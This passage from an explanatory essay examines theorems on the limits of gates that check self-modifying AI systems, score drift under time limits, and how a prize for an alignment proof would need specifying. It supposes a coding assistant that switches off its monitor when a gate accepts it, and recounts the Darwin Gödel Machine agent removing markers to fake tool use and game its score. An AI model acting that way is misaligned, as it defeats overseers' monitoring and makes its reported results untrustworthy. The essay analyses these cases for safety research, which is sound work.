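1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace *p* with *q*.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

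| Gate's decision | Score of *q* | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | It accepted a change that is no improvement, so it isn't sound. |
| Reject | 1 | It rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete. |

The gate always halts, so *q* does too. *q* has to run the gate on its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. For example, a new version of the coding assistant could run the gate on its own code, then leave the monitor on if the gate rejects it and switch the monitor off if the gate accepts it.

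Moser and colleagues next consider an easier task. A search procedure can read the code that generates a list of proposals, and must return one improvement on *p* if the list contains any. Suppose the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and the others are all copies of *p*. If the search picks the first program, that program scores no better than *p*. If it picks a copy of *p* or nothing, it has missed a program that scores 1.

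Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every proposal, has at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Because it always halts, someone could run it on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. At most a third of the sequences give the wrong answer, so the majority would always be right. This would produce a gate without randomness that was always right, which the first theorem rules out.

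Keeping the gate's code secret would make it harder for an attacker to write *q*. But a program that defeats the gate would still exist, and an agent that sees which of its proposals succeed could learn to predict the gate's decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but it gives no reason to think the person would judge better.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge using classical tools. For a single gate, their theorem is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a real gate would be wrong.

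### What a time limit fixes

The argument fails if *q* has too little time to run the gate. Suppose the gate runs each new version for a million steps and counts only the version's output in that time. Checking *q* takes the gate more than a million steps, so *q* can't run the gate and still answer within the limit. *q* therefore scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it by that measure.

Moser and colleagues prove that if the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are also limited, a program can try every proposal and will find an improvement if there is one. They have formalised this result and the two impossibility theorems in the proof checker Lean. But the guarantee covers only the measured score, which can rise while the true score falls.

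Suppose a gate tests the coding assistant on ten jobs and counts only those it completes correctly within a minute. The original assistant does all ten correctly but takes two minutes for each. Every rewrite makes it fast at one job but wrong on another.

| Rewrites accepted | Fast and correct (measured score) | Slow but correct | Wrong | All correct jobs (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
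| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five rewrites because the measured score rises each time, but the assistant ends up failing half the jobs. If one of those jobs is restarting the monitor after a crash, the assistant could lose that ability without anyone trying to fool the gate.

Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit. A three-minute limit would reveal the problem after the first rewrite, when the score fell from 10 to 9. But the same pattern could arise with four-minute jobs, so a longer limit reduces the problem without removing it. Their result shows that such drift is possible, but not how common it is.

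### Safe gates that miss improvements

The first theorem still allows a gate to be sound if it sometimes rejects good changes. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. A better one accepts a change only with a valid proof that the change is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine. If the proof system is sound, this gate must reject *q*, which then outputs 1. The gate has missed an improvement but hasn't let anything harmful through.

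Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could go through all possible proofs and list every change that has a valid one, but no computer can list every real improvement. Some changes are improvements only because the old program would have run forever, and no program can recognise every such case.

That may be acceptable for the sake of safety, but a self-improving system also has to make progress. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets out two conditions for a gate with no fixed end date. The risks of accepting a harmful change at each step must add up to a finite total, and the gate must never stop accepting good changes.

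The risk of accepting a harmful change has to shrink quickly from one step to the next. If it is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, the chance of getting through 99 steps safely is only 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of never accepting a harmful change is 50%. Proofs avoid this build-up of risk if their assumptions are true, but a system that relies on them can keep improving only if enough useful changes can be proved safe.

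### What a prize for goal preservation would have to specify

A sponsor who wanted a proof that the coding assistant keeps its goal would have to decide at least five things before anyone began.

| The sponsor has to define | Possible choice | Risk if the definition is poor |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The assistant's code, its language model and the servers | The proof covers the code but not the model that chooses the actions. |
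| The goal | The monitor receives every record in time to stop the job | The proof covers a monitor that runs but is always too late. |
| The changes allowed | Any edit to the code and any retraining of the model | The proof covers only small edits. |
| Enough progress | The gate accepts at least 80 of 100 useful changes that the sponsor keeps secret | A gate that rejects everything wins. |
| The assumptions allowed | Standard mathematics and a published description of the servers | An entrant assumes the hard part. |

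The fourth requirement calls for a measurement, so even a prize for a proof would probably need some testing. The fifth could decide who wins. If the sponsor allowed the strong assumptions of the tiling theorems, it might get a correct proof about an agent that nobody can build.

### A $10 million prize for a proof about alignment

A forum essay, *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, suggests a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to the fear that the first nuclear test, in 1945, would ignite the atmosphere. The author hopes that a clear proof would push governments to regulate AI companies. A commenter noted that mathematics prizes traditionally reward either a proof or a disproof, and the author agreed that this one should too.

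The proposal makes defining "alignment" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) part of the task. One reply said that getting the definitions and criteria right would be harder than raising the $10 million. The discussion supports this. One commenter suggested that an AI is aligned if its continued existence doesn't eventually make the world unsurvivable for people. Another pointed out that an AI could cause a catastrophe and cease to exist within a year, while one that made the Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years might still have been good.

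Loose definitions would also let trivial entries win. The essay's author accepted that a working thermostat is aligned, so a thermostat could win a prize for showing that an aligned system is possible. One commenter described a program that endlessly changes its own source code and then changes it back. That program provably stays within tight limits, so it would refute the claim that no self-modifying system can.

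Some existing papers might already qualify as impossibility proofs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that verification fails for a fixed AGI, for one that modifies itself, and even when a more capable system does the checking. A prize for proving that "no automatic check can guarantee safe self-improvement" might have to go to that paper or to the theorem by Moser and colleagues.

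However, the *Unverifiability* paper relies partly on Rice's theorem, which rules out only a check that works for every program. A commenter on the essay made the same point about the halting problem. No program can tell, for every other program, whether it halts, but people can easily prove that many particular programs do, and developers need only one aligned AI. To show that developers can't verify even one, a proof would have to establish that nobody can prove any sufficiently capable system safe, which is a much stronger claim.

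Even an impossibility proof might not have the political effect the author wants. One commenter imagined a chief executive telling a senator that the proof's assumptions didn't apply to his company's system. Another doubted that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop a developer who was 99.9% sure. The proof would therefore persuade people only if its assumptions clearly described the systems that companies build.

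### AI-written proofs as entries

For a well-stated theorem, finding the proof may no longer be the hardest part. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude after it had been open since 1859. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after he announced it.

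Writing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and verifying it took only 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Finding that proof was expensive, but proving a theorem about a small gate is probably much easier than either finding the Navier–Stokes proof or writing and verifying it in Lean.

Sponsors can also check formal proofs with little effort. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) forbid people to submit solutions directly, but a sponsor who published a theorem in Lean could accept thousands of proofs and have a computer check them. Thousands of essays would overwhelm any panel of judges.

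TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the Riemann proof as unreadable to humans. The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its prize for this reason, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). A sponsor who only wants a safe assistant could reasonably pay for a proof nobody can read, as long as people can read the theorem and its definitions.

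Stating the theorem may be much harder than checking the proof. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a project that states the problems formally, marks two of them, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as "Statement incomplete, not a valid target". Alignment researchers would have a harder time, because they don't agree on what it means for a language model to have a goal.

The sponsor shouldn't let entrants write the theorem, because an entrant could prove that "if every successor keeps the goal, then every successor keeps the goal". Lean would accept the proof, and its list of the axioms used wouldn't reveal the trick, because the assumption is part of the theorem. A public leaderboard run by Lean avoids this by having people review each new problem before a program checks the solutions.

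Human reviewers can still approve a bad definition. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that removed the markers scored 2 by the researchers' formula. Someone might have been able to prove that it would always score 2, and Lean would have accepted a valid proof, even though the score no longer measured whether the agent was faking its tool use.

A sponsor could look for such gaps before paying for any proofs by publishing a draft of the theorem and offering a bounty for any system that satisfies it but still loses its goal. AI models could help to find such systems. ARC used counterexamples in much the same way to reject ELK proposals. The sponsor would open the main prize only after skilled people had tried for some time to find a counterexample and failed. Engineers would also have to compare the theorem's description of the servers with the real ones, and again whenever the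 servers changed.
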